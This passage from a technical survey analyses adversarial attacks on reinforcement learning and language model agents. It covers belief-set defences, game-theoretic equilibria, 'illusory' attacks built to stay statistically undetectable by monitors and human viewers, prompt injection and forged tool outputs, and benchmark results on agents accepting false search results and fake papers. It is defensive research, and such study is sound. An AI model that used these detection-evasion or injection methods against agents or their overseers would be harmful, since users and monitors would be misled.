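The later experiments show that an attacker can exploit the agent's belief, a question Sun and Zheng had left open. On the small grid, the pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true state, but −435 against attackers that could also see which cells the agent still considered possible. That is still better than the ordinary agent's −612 against attackers trained on it, but much of the pessimistic agent's apparent robustness had depended on attackers being unable to see its belief.

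Belief tracking also takes time and requires knowledge of the environment. Decisions took 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole, although a CartPole decision still took only about a millisecond. In both environments, the researchers gave the agent the exact equations of motion. They also tried a learned belief on CartPole, but it failed.

An agent can be less cautious if it weighs the possibilities instead of preparing for the worst one. If the forger always follows the same rule, Bayes' rule gives the right weights. Suppose 17 and 19 cartons seemed equally likely before tonight's report, and the forger shows 22 four times as often when the true count is 17 as when it is 19. After seeing 22, the agent should consider 17 four times as likely as 19. But the agent can't calculate these weights because it doesn't know the forger's rule.

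Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, guess that rule from the attacker's motives. For each state the agent might be in, they compare how far the observation would push the agent from its proper action with how far the most disruptive false observation would push it. A state gets more weight if the observation would be an effective lie there. Their main version uses these weights only in training and considers only the current observation. Trained this way, the simulated hopper scored 3,766 without an attack, not far below the 4,128 of ordinary PPO. Under a gradient attack it scored 3,465, compared with 128 for ordinary PPO, but the director-and-actor attack lowered its score to 2,580. An attacker who knows how the agent assigns weights could also choose a less obvious lie, one to which the agent gives little weight.

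### When the adversary also remembers

Belaire and colleagues avoid game theory because it assumes that an adversary is always present, which leads to cautious policies and heavy computation. But game theory can show precisely how well any agent with memory could do. Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the SA-MDP as a game in which the agent remembers every report it has received and every action it has taken, while the adversary also remembers the true states.

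In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, for a fixed distribution of starting states, the policies with the best worst-case value are exactly those that belong to some Nash equilibrium. An agent following such a policy therefore loses nothing if the adversary learns the policy in advance, provided the adversary cannot predict the agent's random choices.

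If the game has a finite number of steps, each side has finitely many complete plans, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in random mixtures of plans. An endless game can be approximated by stopping play after N steps. The rewards left out total at most max|R| · γᴺ/(1−γ), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Some sequence of equilibria from these longer and longer games therefore approaches an equilibrium of the endless game.

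The starting distribution has to be fixed because, even with memory, no policy is best from every starting state in the three-state example, where the agent should move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3. Memory does not help because the agent can see the same history whether it starts in S1 or S3. Suppose some policy with memory were best from every start. It would have to earn the full 100 from S3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from S1, as the coin flip does. To earn anything from S1 when the reports are true, the agent must at some point move, after seeing S1 and staying some number of times. If the agent starts in S3 instead, an adversary can produce the same history by reporting S1 each time. The agent then stays in S3 until it reaches the point where it may move. Moving there loses a reward, so the policy's value from S3 is below 100, which contradicts the assumption.

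To compute equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, a multi-step game in which only one player sees the true state. An existing solver for such games required both players to move at once, but in an SA-MDP the adversary reports before the agent acts. The conversion therefore splits each step into two halves. In the first, the adversary chooses a report while the agent makes a dummy move, and in the second, the agent acts while the adversary makes a dummy move. Discounting by √γ per half-step and dividing each reward by √γ leaves the total discounted reward unchanged, because (√γ)²ᵗ⁺¹ · R/√γ = γᵗR.

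The solver calculates a lower and an upper limit on the value of the game and narrows the gap until it is below a chosen tolerance. It then returns an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain more than that tolerance by switching strategies. Kaplowitz and colleagues give the first algorithm that finds one for agents with memory.

The agent can end up worse off when both it and the adversary have memory. In a small game from the paper, the agent first chooses A or B. A leads to state s2 or s3 with equal probability, and B leads to s1 or s2. The agent then has to choose the right action for its state. The right action earns 2 in s2 and 0 in the other states, and a wrong action loses 1 or 2. The adversary can either report the true state or report s1 as s2, s2 as s3, and s3 as s1.

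If the agent first chooses A, the adversary gains by often reporting s2 as s3, so that the agent cannot tell the two apart. If the agent first chooses B, the adversary gains by reporting s2 truthfully and s1 as s2. A memoryless adversary must treat s2 the same way after either choice. Its best strategy is to lie half the time, and the agent then earns 0.25 on average. An adversary that remembers the agent's first choice can use the right lie after each one, which reduces the agent's average to 0.

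Memory helped the agent in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues studied 12 decisions of 30 frames each. From the game's usual start, the agent's best sequence of moves did not depend on what it saw, so false screens could not hurt it. They therefore started the game at random from one of two positions with similar screens, which the adversary could pass off as each other. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both sides memory recovered roughly three-fifths of the agent's loss. The result comes from one short stretch of one game, set up so that false screens would matter, and the theory allows memory to either help or hurt the agent.

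The Freeway calculation took about two seconds, because many of the game's states behave identically and can be merged. Solving randomly generated games with four actions per step took 0.08 seconds for four steps, 1.5 for six, 52 for eight and 2,200 for ten, with memory use peaking at 8.6 gigabytes. If every two further steps multiplied the time by only 20, a game of twenty steps would take more than two centuries. Faster approximate solvers exist, but they provide no guarantee on the gap.

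### Attacks that look like normal operation

A belief set catches only impossible reports, not those that are possible but suspiciously unlikely. If the owner's app showed record milk sales every day for a month, she could believe any one day's figure but not the whole month's. She could then stop trusting the app and count the cartons herself.

Detection matters most when the attacker can make large changes, because other defences then do little. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) found that adding random noise to observations, a common defence, improved attacked agents' performance by 61% on average when the permitted changes were small, but by 15% when they were four times as large. The paper then examined how much damage an attacker can do without giving the victim any statistical sign of the attack.

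Let P(h) be the probability that the victim experiences history h, a sequence of observations and actions, when nobody attacks. Let Q(h) be its probability under attack. (This Q is unrelated to the action values above.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₕ P(h) log [ P(h) / Q(h) ]

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. An *illusory attack* lowers the victim's reward as much as possible while keeping this divergence within a chosen limit. If the limit is zero and the attacker still makes some false reports, the attack is a *perfect illusory attack*.

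The KL divergence is a natural choice because it limits every possible detector. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in a share α of normal histories and catches a share D of attacked ones. Then

α log(α/D) + (1−α) log[ (1−α)/(1−D) ] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q)

If the divergence is 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and the false-alarm rate is 3%, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked histories. If the divergence is zero, the detection rate D must equal the false-alarm rate α. The detector then flags attacked and normal histories equally often, so its alarms don't help tell whether a history was attacked.

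Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single decision. The world is in one of two states, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The victim sees which state it is and chooses between two actions. The paper's totals follow if the right action has a reward of 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and the wrong action has a reward of 0. Without an attack, the victim's average reward is then 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 1.

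An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's earnings to 0. But the victim then sees the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, which becomes obvious after a few dozen rounds. To stay undetectable, the attacker can always lie in the first state but only half the time in the second. The victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It sees the second state the rest of the time, and half of those reports are true. So the victim acts correctly in one round out of three, always in the second state, and earns 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6.

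Staying hidden reduces the damage this attacker does by only a sixth, but the reduction depends on how common the two states are. To keep the reported frequencies unchanged, the attacker has to balance every false report of the second state with a false report of the first. The attacker could therefore lie in every round if the two states were equally common, but in at most two rounds out of a hundred if the first state came up only once in a hundred rounds.

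### Tests against detectors and people

Over many steps, the attacker also has to make each observation follow plausibly from the last. Franzmeyer and colleagues did this by simulating a fake world for the victim. At the start of an episode, the attacker reports the mirror image of the true state, such as a pole leaning left instead of right. The starting states are symmetric, so the mirror image is just as likely as the original. After each of the victim's actions, the attacker reports what would have happened in the fake world. The reports are consistent with the laws of motion, but the real pole falls because the victim is responding to the fake one.

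They compared this perfect attack with the learned adversary of 2021, which ignores detection, and with an illusory attack they trained by reinforcement learning. The detector learned from normal episodes, and they set it to raise false alarms in about 3% of them. Each cell below gives the victim's return, then the share of episodes the detector flagged.

| Task | No attack | Learned adversary | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
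|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

On CartPole, staying hidden barely weakened the attack. On the hopper, the victim still earned 71% of its normal return under the perfect attack, perhaps because a hopping robot's starting posture matters less than a pole's initial lean.

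The figures for the trained attack need some caution because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted its detectability limit to the sensitivity of this detector, so a better one might catch it. In training, they also replaced the KL divergence with a simpler measure, the squared distance between each reported observation and the one predicted by the laws of motion. The perfect attack does not depend on the choice of detector, but it needs symmetric starting states, a model of the dynamics and freedom to make large changes to every observation.

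People did no better than the software. Ten graduate students watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory clip. They marked 81% of videos with the learned adversary, 32% of those with the trained illusory attack, and 34% of normal videos. With so few participants and so many false alarms, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the illusory attack.

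### Why a better detector would not be enough

Improving the detector can't help against a perfect illusory attack, because attacked histories have the same distribution as normal ones. Any check on the history, whether by a belief set, a statistical test or a person watching a screen, will therefore have the same distribution of results with or without the attack. More memory gives the agent a longer history to examine, but the attacker has made the longer history look normal too.

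Belief tracking is also subject to this limit. It keeps the true state in M only if the agent has correctly assumed how far a report can be from the truth. If the attacker can distort reports more than the agent assumed, the agent may discard the real world and act as if the fake one were real. If the agent allows for errors of any size, the reports can't rule out any states, so M never becomes smaller than the set of states the agent's actions could have led to.

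A forger with full control of the app could do the same to the shop owner. The forger would track the stock on an imaginary shelf, adding her orders each night and subtracting a plausible number of sales each day. The app's record would look like a normal month's while the real shelf stood empty. She would find out only from something the forger does not control, such as a customer complaining that there is no milk. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude such signals by assuming that the victim cannot see its true reward during the attack.

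## Which of these results hold for language model agents?

Almost nobody has applied the SA-MDP directly to language model agents. The closest attempt since 2025 is *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which models chats in which a user tries to steer a model towards harmful answers. Its adversary writes the user's messages, not tool outputs. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, cover tools but describe the agent as an ordinary partially observable decision process. Finding out which results carry over requires comparing the theory's assumptions with what attackers of agents can do.

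### Fitting an agent into the model

For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might read each invoice, look up the supplier's record, and then pay the invoice or hold it. The true state s includes whether the invoice is genuine, the transition probabilities p describe how the agent's tool calls change the world, and the reward R measures how well the outcome serves the company.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool call as a function that takes the call's arguments and the current state of the world and returns an observation and a new state. An SA-MDP adversary may change the observation but not the new state. The perturbation set B(s) therefore contains every output the attacker could show the agent in state s. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of recorded agent runs with planted injections, limits its attacker in the same way. The attacker controls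 the content of some observation but not the user's instruction, the model's weights or the tools themselves.

In an SA-MDP, the agent sees the complete true state whenever nobody attacks it. This doesn't hold for a language model agent, which has incomplete information even when all its tools are accurate, because a tool output covers only a small part of the world.

The other difference is that the model chooses its next action from the whole context, while the simplest SA-MDP agents use only the latest observation. Treating the entire context as the observation removes this difference, because the model then needs no other memory to choose an action. But a false tool output normally stays in the context, so it alters every later observation too. The attacker also can't take it back, whereas an SA-MDP adversary can choose each false observation independently of earlier ones.

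Wen and colleagues measured how much this persistence might matter on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the tool outputs of simulated settings such as offices and banks. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first met an injection in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and 0% in round four. The round of the first injection probably varies by task, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap. Later injections also leave fewer actions to corrupt.

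### A planted command as a false observation

In a video game, the reward sets the goal, and training fits the policy to it. A language model agent gets a new goal with each request and reads it from the same context that holds the tool outputs. The SA-MDP can cover this if the state includes the user's goal as well as the facts. A planted instruction to pay an invoice is then a false observation about the goal, because the model responds as if the user had asked for it.

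On this reading, instruction injection is one kind of false observation, and it works because the model gets both its goals and its facts from text. This is an inference, not a published result, though some existing definitions are close to it. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) defines an attacked context as one that differs from the clean context only inside tool observations. *Beyond Instruction Override*, the study with the marketplace refund, lists the objective among the beliefs that planted text can target.

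The worst-case equation needs no change. The false observation appears only inside the policy π, and the minimum selects whichever text leads to the worst outcome, whether it is a command or a factual claim. If a perfect filter removes all commands from B(s), the minimum can't fall, because the set is smaller, but it can easily stay the same. For example, if a forged supplier record gets the invoice paid as reliably as a command does, the filter doesn't improve the worst case.

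Commands and false facts differ in how well an ideal agent could resist them. The user's request arrives through a channel that the attacker cannot write to, so the agent already has the true goal, and a stranger's command doesn't change which action is best. Faint pixel noise in Pong doesn't change the best action either, so Li and colleagues' result for such noise should also apply to commands, and the agent should lose nothing by resisting them.

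Dhouib and colleagues use a similar idea in training, where the goal is for the defended model to behave on the attacked context as the original model does on the clean one. This is possible when the attack adds a removable span of text to otherwise accurate data, but not when it replaces the one figure the agent needs, because the clean figure is no longer there to recover. An agent that behaved the same way regardless of the figure would be ignoring information it needs.

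This distinction is harder to draw in practice because tool outputs can contain legitimate instructions. Dhouib and colleagues describe a service that asks the agent to confirm a change by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. In *AgentDrift*, genuine and planted text are strings in the same field, so the agent cannot tell them apart by origin. Some commands also depend on a false fact. In Zscaler's example, fake documentation presented a paid licence as the way to fix an error. Ignoring third-party commands is harmless only if the user's task would never require the agent to follow one.

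### Testing the assumptions

A worst-case value computed for the SA-MDP adversary is still valid if real attackers are weaker than that adversary, though it may be too pessimistic. It is no longer a guarantee if they are stronger.

| SA-MDP assumption | For agents | Why | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False observations are close to the true ones | Fails | A one-character edit can change which action is right | Define B(s) by the fields an attacker can write |
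| The adversary knows the true state and the policy | Weakened | Authors of planted text often can't see the user's request | Worst-case values remain valid but may be too low |
| The adversary wants only to lower the agent's reward | Weakened | Most attackers want something for themselves | Measure harm to the user and success for the attacker separately |
| The adversary follows a fixed rule based on the current state | Weakened | Planted text cannot react, but a tool operator can | Let the rule depend on the whole context |
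| The adversary leaves the world untouched | Holds for altered outputs, fails for some tool operators | Whoever runs a payment tool can also redirect the money | Model changes to the world separately |

#### Small changes

Measures of distance between texts do not track how much a change matters to a decision. Changing the authorised refund from $899.99 to $1,074.99 takes five character edits, and changing a stock count from 2 to 20 takes one. Translating a page into French changes nearly every word but should not affect what the agent does.

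*AgentRobustBench* tests agents with typos in the user's request and paraphrases of requests and tool descriptions. These changes are the closest textual equivalent to sensor noise because they don't change the right action. An agent that handles all of them could still act on a manipulated observation, for example by paying a forged invoice.

Liu and colleagues give a safety guarantee against small edits. The adversary starts each turn from a reference message and may change up to five characters. If the model stays safe with probability at least p on every turn, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty. They improve the bound by grouping similar stages of a conversation and bounding the risk within and between the groups. For GPT-4o, the best of six older models they tested, the improved bound was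 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten.

Liu and colleagues also tried a stronger attack modelled on Crescendo, which begins with harmless questions and escalates. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations, which is above the bound. But the formal guarantee doesn't apply to such attacks, as they acknowledge, because whole new messages far exceed the five-character limit. They also estimated some of the quantities in the bound by sampling. The adversary's messages also change the state of the conversation, which violates the assumption that the attack leaves the world unchanged.

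They suggest measuring distance by meaning instead, for instance with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together. This might help against gradual persuasion, but it seems less promising against false data, because two records that differ only in a bank account number may have very similar embeddings.

It is more natural to define B(s) by the fields of an output that an attacker can write. Let W be the set of these fields. Then B(s) contains every output that matches the true one outside W, with any text inside W. For an outside supplier, W might include the description on an invoice but not the company's own purchase record. An attacker who controls the tool can write every field.

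Researchers already use limits of this kind. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning and lets it edit only a designated part of the input. *Admissable* (2026) studies reinforcement learning agents whose adversary chooses which features to hide, so its attacks also affect whole fields rather than shifting values by small distances.

A limit of this kind still allows the extreme case that Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude in 2020. If the agent's decision depends on a field in W, the attacker can make any two states look the same in that field, much as in their three-state example. The attacker has no influence over a decision that depends only on fields outside W, provided that the agent actually ignores the fields in W.

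#### Knowledge

The SA-MDP adversary knows the true state and the agent's policy. *IterInject* (2026) refines injections using feedback from earlier attempts. Its attacker can observe the agent's visible actions and the tool outputs, but not the user's request, the system prompt or the model's parameters. Dhouib and colleagues assume an attacker with even less information, who chooses the text independently of the defended model.

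An attacker may nevertheless know the part of the state that matters. For example, someone who forges an invoice knows it is forged, while the agent doesn't. The attacker can also practise on a publicly available model, even without knowing the exact software around it, and improve by trial and error, as *GPT-Red* and *IterInject* do. The adversaries trained against simulated robots improved in the same way.

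#### Opposed interests

Kaplowitz and colleagues treat the SA-MDP as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. Dhouib and colleagues instead separately check whether the final state of the world satisfies the user's request and whether it satisfies the attacker's goal. A single run can satisfy both. For example, an agent might book the right flight and also send the user's passport number to a stranger.

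The worst case covers harms such as the theft of the passport number only if the reward accounts for them. If the reward counts only completed tasks, the agent in this example loses no reward when the number is stolen, so an adversary that minimises reward has no reason to steal it.

#### A fixed rule

A planted web page is less flexible than an SA-MDP adversary because its text stays the same whatever the agent does. A tool operator is more flexible than the simplest SA-MDP adversary because each false response can depend on all the earlier calls. The theory can still handle the operator if the state includes the agent's context. The operator then needs only a fixed rule, provided the rule can depend on everything the agent has read and done. But there are far more possible contexts than stock counts, so nobody can solve the worst-case equation exactly for a general-purpose agent.

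#### An untouched world

The assumption that manipulated observations leave the environment unchanged often holds for language model agents, because a false entry in a tool's output doesn't alter the bank balance or supplier it describes. The assumption is harder to apply when the agent's task is to explore information. Zhan and colleagues built fake academic papers that cite one another in loops, where an agent following references can get stuck. Because they count these papers as places the agent has visited, the false observations are part of the agent's environment.

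The older robust Markov decision process is a better model of an attacker who changes the consequences of actions rather than the agent's observations. Neither model alone covers an attacker who does both, such as a compromised payment service that sends money elsewhere and reports that the right supplier received it.

### What false records cost an invoice agent

Suppose that 90% of the invoices the agent receives are genuine and 10% are forged. Paying a genuine invoice earns 1, paying a forged one loses 20, and holding either earns 0. (A real company would lose something by not paying its suppliers, but zero keeps the arithmetic simple.) The supplier record labels each invoice as genuine or forged, and without an attack the label is always right. The agent pays when the label is "genuine" and holds the invoice otherwise.

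With an accurate record, the agent earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per invoice on average. If an attacker relabels the forged invoices as genuine, the agent pays every invoice and its average falls to 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

An attacker who can change any label does the most damage by marking forged invoices as genuine and genuine ones as forged. The agent then pays only the forged invoices and averages −2. This attacker is the optimal adversary of the SA-MDP. A fraudster would have no reason to mark genuine invoices as forged, because blocking them brings in no money. The gap between −1.1 and −2 comes entirely from assuming that the attacker's interests are opposed to the agent's.

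The attacker may also want to keep the usual proportion of labels, as in an illusory attack, so that an auditor who counts them notices nothing. The attacker must then label one genuine invoice as forged for each forged invoice it labels as genuine. The agent pays 80% of all invoices correctly and 10% wrongly, for an average of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

| What the attacker can do to the record | Average per invoice if the agent trusts it |
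|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 |
| Relabel forged invoices as genuine | −1.1 |
| Relabel any invoice, keeping the usual proportions | −1.2 |
| Relabel any invoice | −2 |

A fraudster therefore loses no money by avoiding detection, because the forged invoices still get paid. The company loses slightly more than it would to a careless fraudster, because some of its genuine suppliers go unpaid.

An agent that holds every invoice earns 0 under all these attacks, and no other way of using the record can guarantee more. To see why, let a be the probability that the agent pays when the label is "genuine" and b the probability that it pays when the label is "forged". An attacker with full control gives each genuine invoice whichever label makes payment less likely, and each forged invoice whichever makes it more likely. The average is then

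0.9 × min(a, b) − 2 × max(a, b)

This is below zero unless a and b are both zero, so randomising doesn't help here either. If a policy sometimes pays, the weaker attackers in the table can also push it to zero or below.

The guarantee depends on how common forgeries are. If 2% of invoices were forged, an agent that paid every invoice without looking at the record would earn 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58, the best guarantee possible against an attacker with full control of the labels. In both cases, the agent gets its best guarantee by ignoring the record, because a channel that an attacker fully controls can't improve the worst case, even if it is useful when there is no attack.

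*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the adversary as trying to push the agent's beliefs as far as possible from the truth. The invoice example suggests that this distance is a poor measure of harm. Relabelling only the forged invoices makes 10% of the labels false and costs the company 2.0 per invoice, about 70% of the 2.9 it loses when all the labels are false. The additional false labels don't benefit a fraudster.

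Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has no independent way to check what its tools return. Suppose instead that the company can buy a check that nobody can corrupt, perhaps a phone call to a number already on file, for 0.05 per invoice. An agent that checks every invoice and ignores the record earns 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 under all the attacks in the table. If the alternative is to hold every invoice, the check would be worth buying at any price below 0.9.

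Checking only the invoices labelled genuine would save a little money when nobody is attacking, and it would still protect the company against a fraudster who wants to be paid. But an attacker who wanted to hurt the company could label all its genuine invoices as forged, and the agent would then hold them without checking.

### Reading the bound with numbers

The theory gives an upper bound of α·δ on the damage from an attack. Here δ is the largest change that a false observation can cause in the agent's behaviour, measured by total variation distance, and α is a constant that depends on γ and the size of the rewards.

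Take rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, which gives most of the weight to roughly the next ten steps, α is 182. The agent's total value can only lie between −10 and 10, so no attack can cost more than 20. The bound is therefore informative only if δ is below 20/182, or about 0.11. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 and the largest possible loss is 200, so δ has to be below about 0.01. (Correcting the apparent slip in the constant raises α to 200 and 20,000, which barely changes these thresholds.)

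If a false observation changes even one of a deterministic agent's choices, δ equals 1. Sampling the model's output at random does not lower δ much. For example, an agent that pays 98% of invoices with an approved record and 3% of those without one has a δ of at least 0.95. Because δ is a maximum over all states and allowed false observations, one state in which a false observation easily misleads the agent is enough to make the bound useless.

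A language model agent often has only one reward that matters, which is whether the task succeeded. The same reasoning then gives a simpler limit. If each false context changes the distribution of the next action by at most δ, the attacked agent takes the same actions as the unattacked one for H steps with probability at least (1−δ)ᴴ. Its success rate can therefore fall by at most

1 − (1−δ)ᴴ

With δ = 0.01, this bound is about 10 percentage points over ten tool calls and 33 over forty. It has the same form as Liu and colleagues' simple bound for conversations and, like that bound, becomes large in long tasks.

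An agent needs a large δ to make use of its tools. In the invoice example, δ is the difference between a and b. When nobody attacks, an agent limited to a δ of 0.11 does best by paying 11% of the invoices labelled genuine and none of the others. It then earns about 0.10 per invoice instead of 0.9. The simulated humanoid, by contrast, could become less sensitive to small errors in its joint readings and still walk.

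So the training penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from the bound suits differences that should not affect the agent's decision, such as a stranger's command in an invoice's description. Dhouib and colleagues use a similar penalty in training, on differences between the model's predictions on attacked contexts and the original model's predictions on clean ones. Such a penalty would teach the agent to disregard the evidence if it were applied to a field that the decision depends on.

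### How much error can a policy tolerate?

It is more practical to ask how wrong the observations can be before the agent's performance becomes unacceptable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how to answer this for a given policy in a partially observable decision process. The designer specifies the normal probability of each observation in each state and the largest acceptable loss of value. The paper's algorithm then finds the largest amount by which all these probabilities can change without exceeding that loss.

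The search is simple because a larger permitted error never improves worst-case performance. The algorithm tries the midpoint of the range, calculates the worst-case performance there, and discards the half that can't contain the answer. It repeats this until the range is small enough.

Suppose the supplier record normally mislabels 1% of invoices of each kind. Trusting it then earns 0.871 per invoice. If the error rate for both kinds rises to e, the average is

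0.9(1−e) − 2e = 0.9 − 2.9e

A company that needs an average of at least 0.5 can tolerate an error rate of up to 13.8%, which is 12.8 percentage points above normal. Above 31%, it would do better to hold every invoice. These figures are easier to act on than a bound with a constant of 182, because the company can compare them with what it knows about its records.

Kraske and colleagues consider two kinds of error. The probabilities of "sticky" errors can depend on the state and the action but don't change over time. The probabilities of "non-sticky" errors can also depend on what has happened so far.

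They illustrate the difference with a rover that can take a short route through sand or a safe detour. It can cross the sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and it gets stuck otherwise. Suppose the grains are large and angular. If the rover has measured the size correctly, a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand, where it gets stuck. If it has misread the size as small, the same false reading sends it on the detour, and the true reading of "angular" would send it into the sand. A sticky adversary has to use one error rate for texture in both cases, while a non-sticky one can choose the more harmful reading each time.

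Planted text is closer to the sticky version, and an operator who adapts each response is closer to the non-sticky one. A policy can never tolerate more non-sticky error than sticky error. The non-sticky limit is also easier to compute, because each error can be chosen separately. The time needed to compute it grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the time for the sticky limit can grow up to exponentially. Kraske and colleagues ran their methods on problems with tens of thousands of states.

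Their algorithm can't be applied directly to a language model agent because it needs a complete model of the task and a policy written as a finite-state controller, which has a limited number of memory states and a fixed action for each. It also rules out observations that never occur under normal conditions. If the supplier record were normally perfect, the method would allow no false labels, and the agent would appear able to tolerate any error. An injection often consists of text that the tool would never normally return, so the method is better suited to ordinary-looking false data than to injections.

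One could still measure how much falsification an agent tolerates by replacing a growing share of its records with false ones until its performance falls below the required level. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) describes attacks on drones' satellite positioning in a similar way. With probability R, the drone receives an adversarial position from a bounded set, and otherwise it receives the true one. The agent experiment would give only an upper limit on what the agent tolerates, because better forgeries might do more damage.

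Which records an attacker falsifies matters at least as much as what share of them. If the experimenters corrupt 10% of the invoice labels at random, the agent still earns 0.61 on average and looks fairly robust. If a fraudster corrupts the same share but targets the labels of forged invoices, the average falls to −1.1. A useful test would therefore report the error rate separately for cases where a mistake is expensive.

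## How do current agents behave when their tools return false results?

Language model agents often accept false tool results, including ones that contradict what the model learned in training. Zhan and colleagues tested this with a proxy that rewrites tool responses. In one test, five of the ten search results an agent received supported the wrong verdict on a factual claim. In the other, a database of academic papers contained fake papers that cited one another in loops.

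Both tests were also run on five models released after the main experiments. On average, these models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time and opened a fake paper in 72.7% of runs. GPT-5.2 was wrong 39.1% of the time and opened a fake paper in 51.1% of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 26.3% and 58.0%.

### False search results and fake papers

Zhan and colleagues call the general threat *adversarial environmental injection* and their test software POTEMKIN. The agent uses its normal prompt and calls its tools as usual, but a proxy answers the calls from a stored copy of each source. The proxy makes the same alterations every time, so all models receive the same material. The main experiments included more than 11,000 runs on five older models, with up to ten tool calls allowed per task.

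The first test follows PoisonedRAG, an earlier study in which Zou and colleagues planted malicious texts in the document store that a language model searches before answering. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. Zhan and colleagues took 150 claims that human fact-checkers had judged and had Gemini 2.5 write passages supporting the wrong verdict. They measured the drift rate, which is the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, excluding runs in which the agent declines to give a verdict.

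The older models were wrong 7.9% of the time when all the passages were genuine, and 40.2% of the time when one of the ten was false. The error rate reached 55.8% with three false passages and 57.9% with five. The first false passage accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of the search results.

The style of the false text also affected the drift rate, which was 54.8% for passages in the neutral tone of a news agency, 42.4% for formal passages full of citations, and 36.9% for informal rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust text that openly tries to persuade, but they did not test this. They also report that agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") and 6.8% when it was confident. Those percentages seem to come from only about ten and five wrong verdicts,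 which is too few to rely on.

For the second test, they inserted fake papers into a collection of 9,878 real ones. The references in each fake led to other fakes and, after two, three or five steps, back to the first, forming a loop. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B was asked to review the most influential papers on Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. It found a fake survey, supposedly published at a prestigious venue and cited 450 times, spent 75% of its paper look-ups inside the loop, and then listed the survey as a key source with high confidence.

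| Model | Wrong verdicts, half the passages false | Runs in which it opened a fake paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

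The newer models, in the last five rows, gave fewer wrong verdicts. Zhan and colleagues describe these models' trap entry rate as essentially unchanged, but this is true only if Llama-3 is excluded from the older models. The older models averaged 72.7% without Llama-3, whose very low rate has another explanation, and 59.1% with it.

An agent reviewing the literature has to open a paper to judge it, so opening a fake one is not much of a mistake in itself. The share of steps an agent wastes on fake papers is more informative. It was about 19% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and 57% for Qwen3.5.

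Zhan and colleagues argue that the two weaknesses are separate. They used features of a run, such as the wording of the false text or the number of tool calls, to train a classifier to predict whether one attack would succeed, then tested it on the other attack. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Different features therefore seem to matter for each attack.

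The paper's figures do not support its further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Models with fewer wrong verdicts also tended to open fewer fake papers, with a rank correlation of 0.8 among the older five and 0.5 among the newer five (1 would mean the same order on both tests, and −1 the reverse order). Five models are too few to establish a correlation, but there is no sign of a trade-off. Still, a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows.

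The trap test covers only citations, where the agent's whole job is to follow references. It doesn't show whether a coding agent would follow a fake chain of software packages, or a shopping agent a fake chain of links. Neither test involves an irreversible action, such as sending money, so they leave open whether an agent would be more careful before a payment than before a verdict.

### When an agent hardly uses its tools

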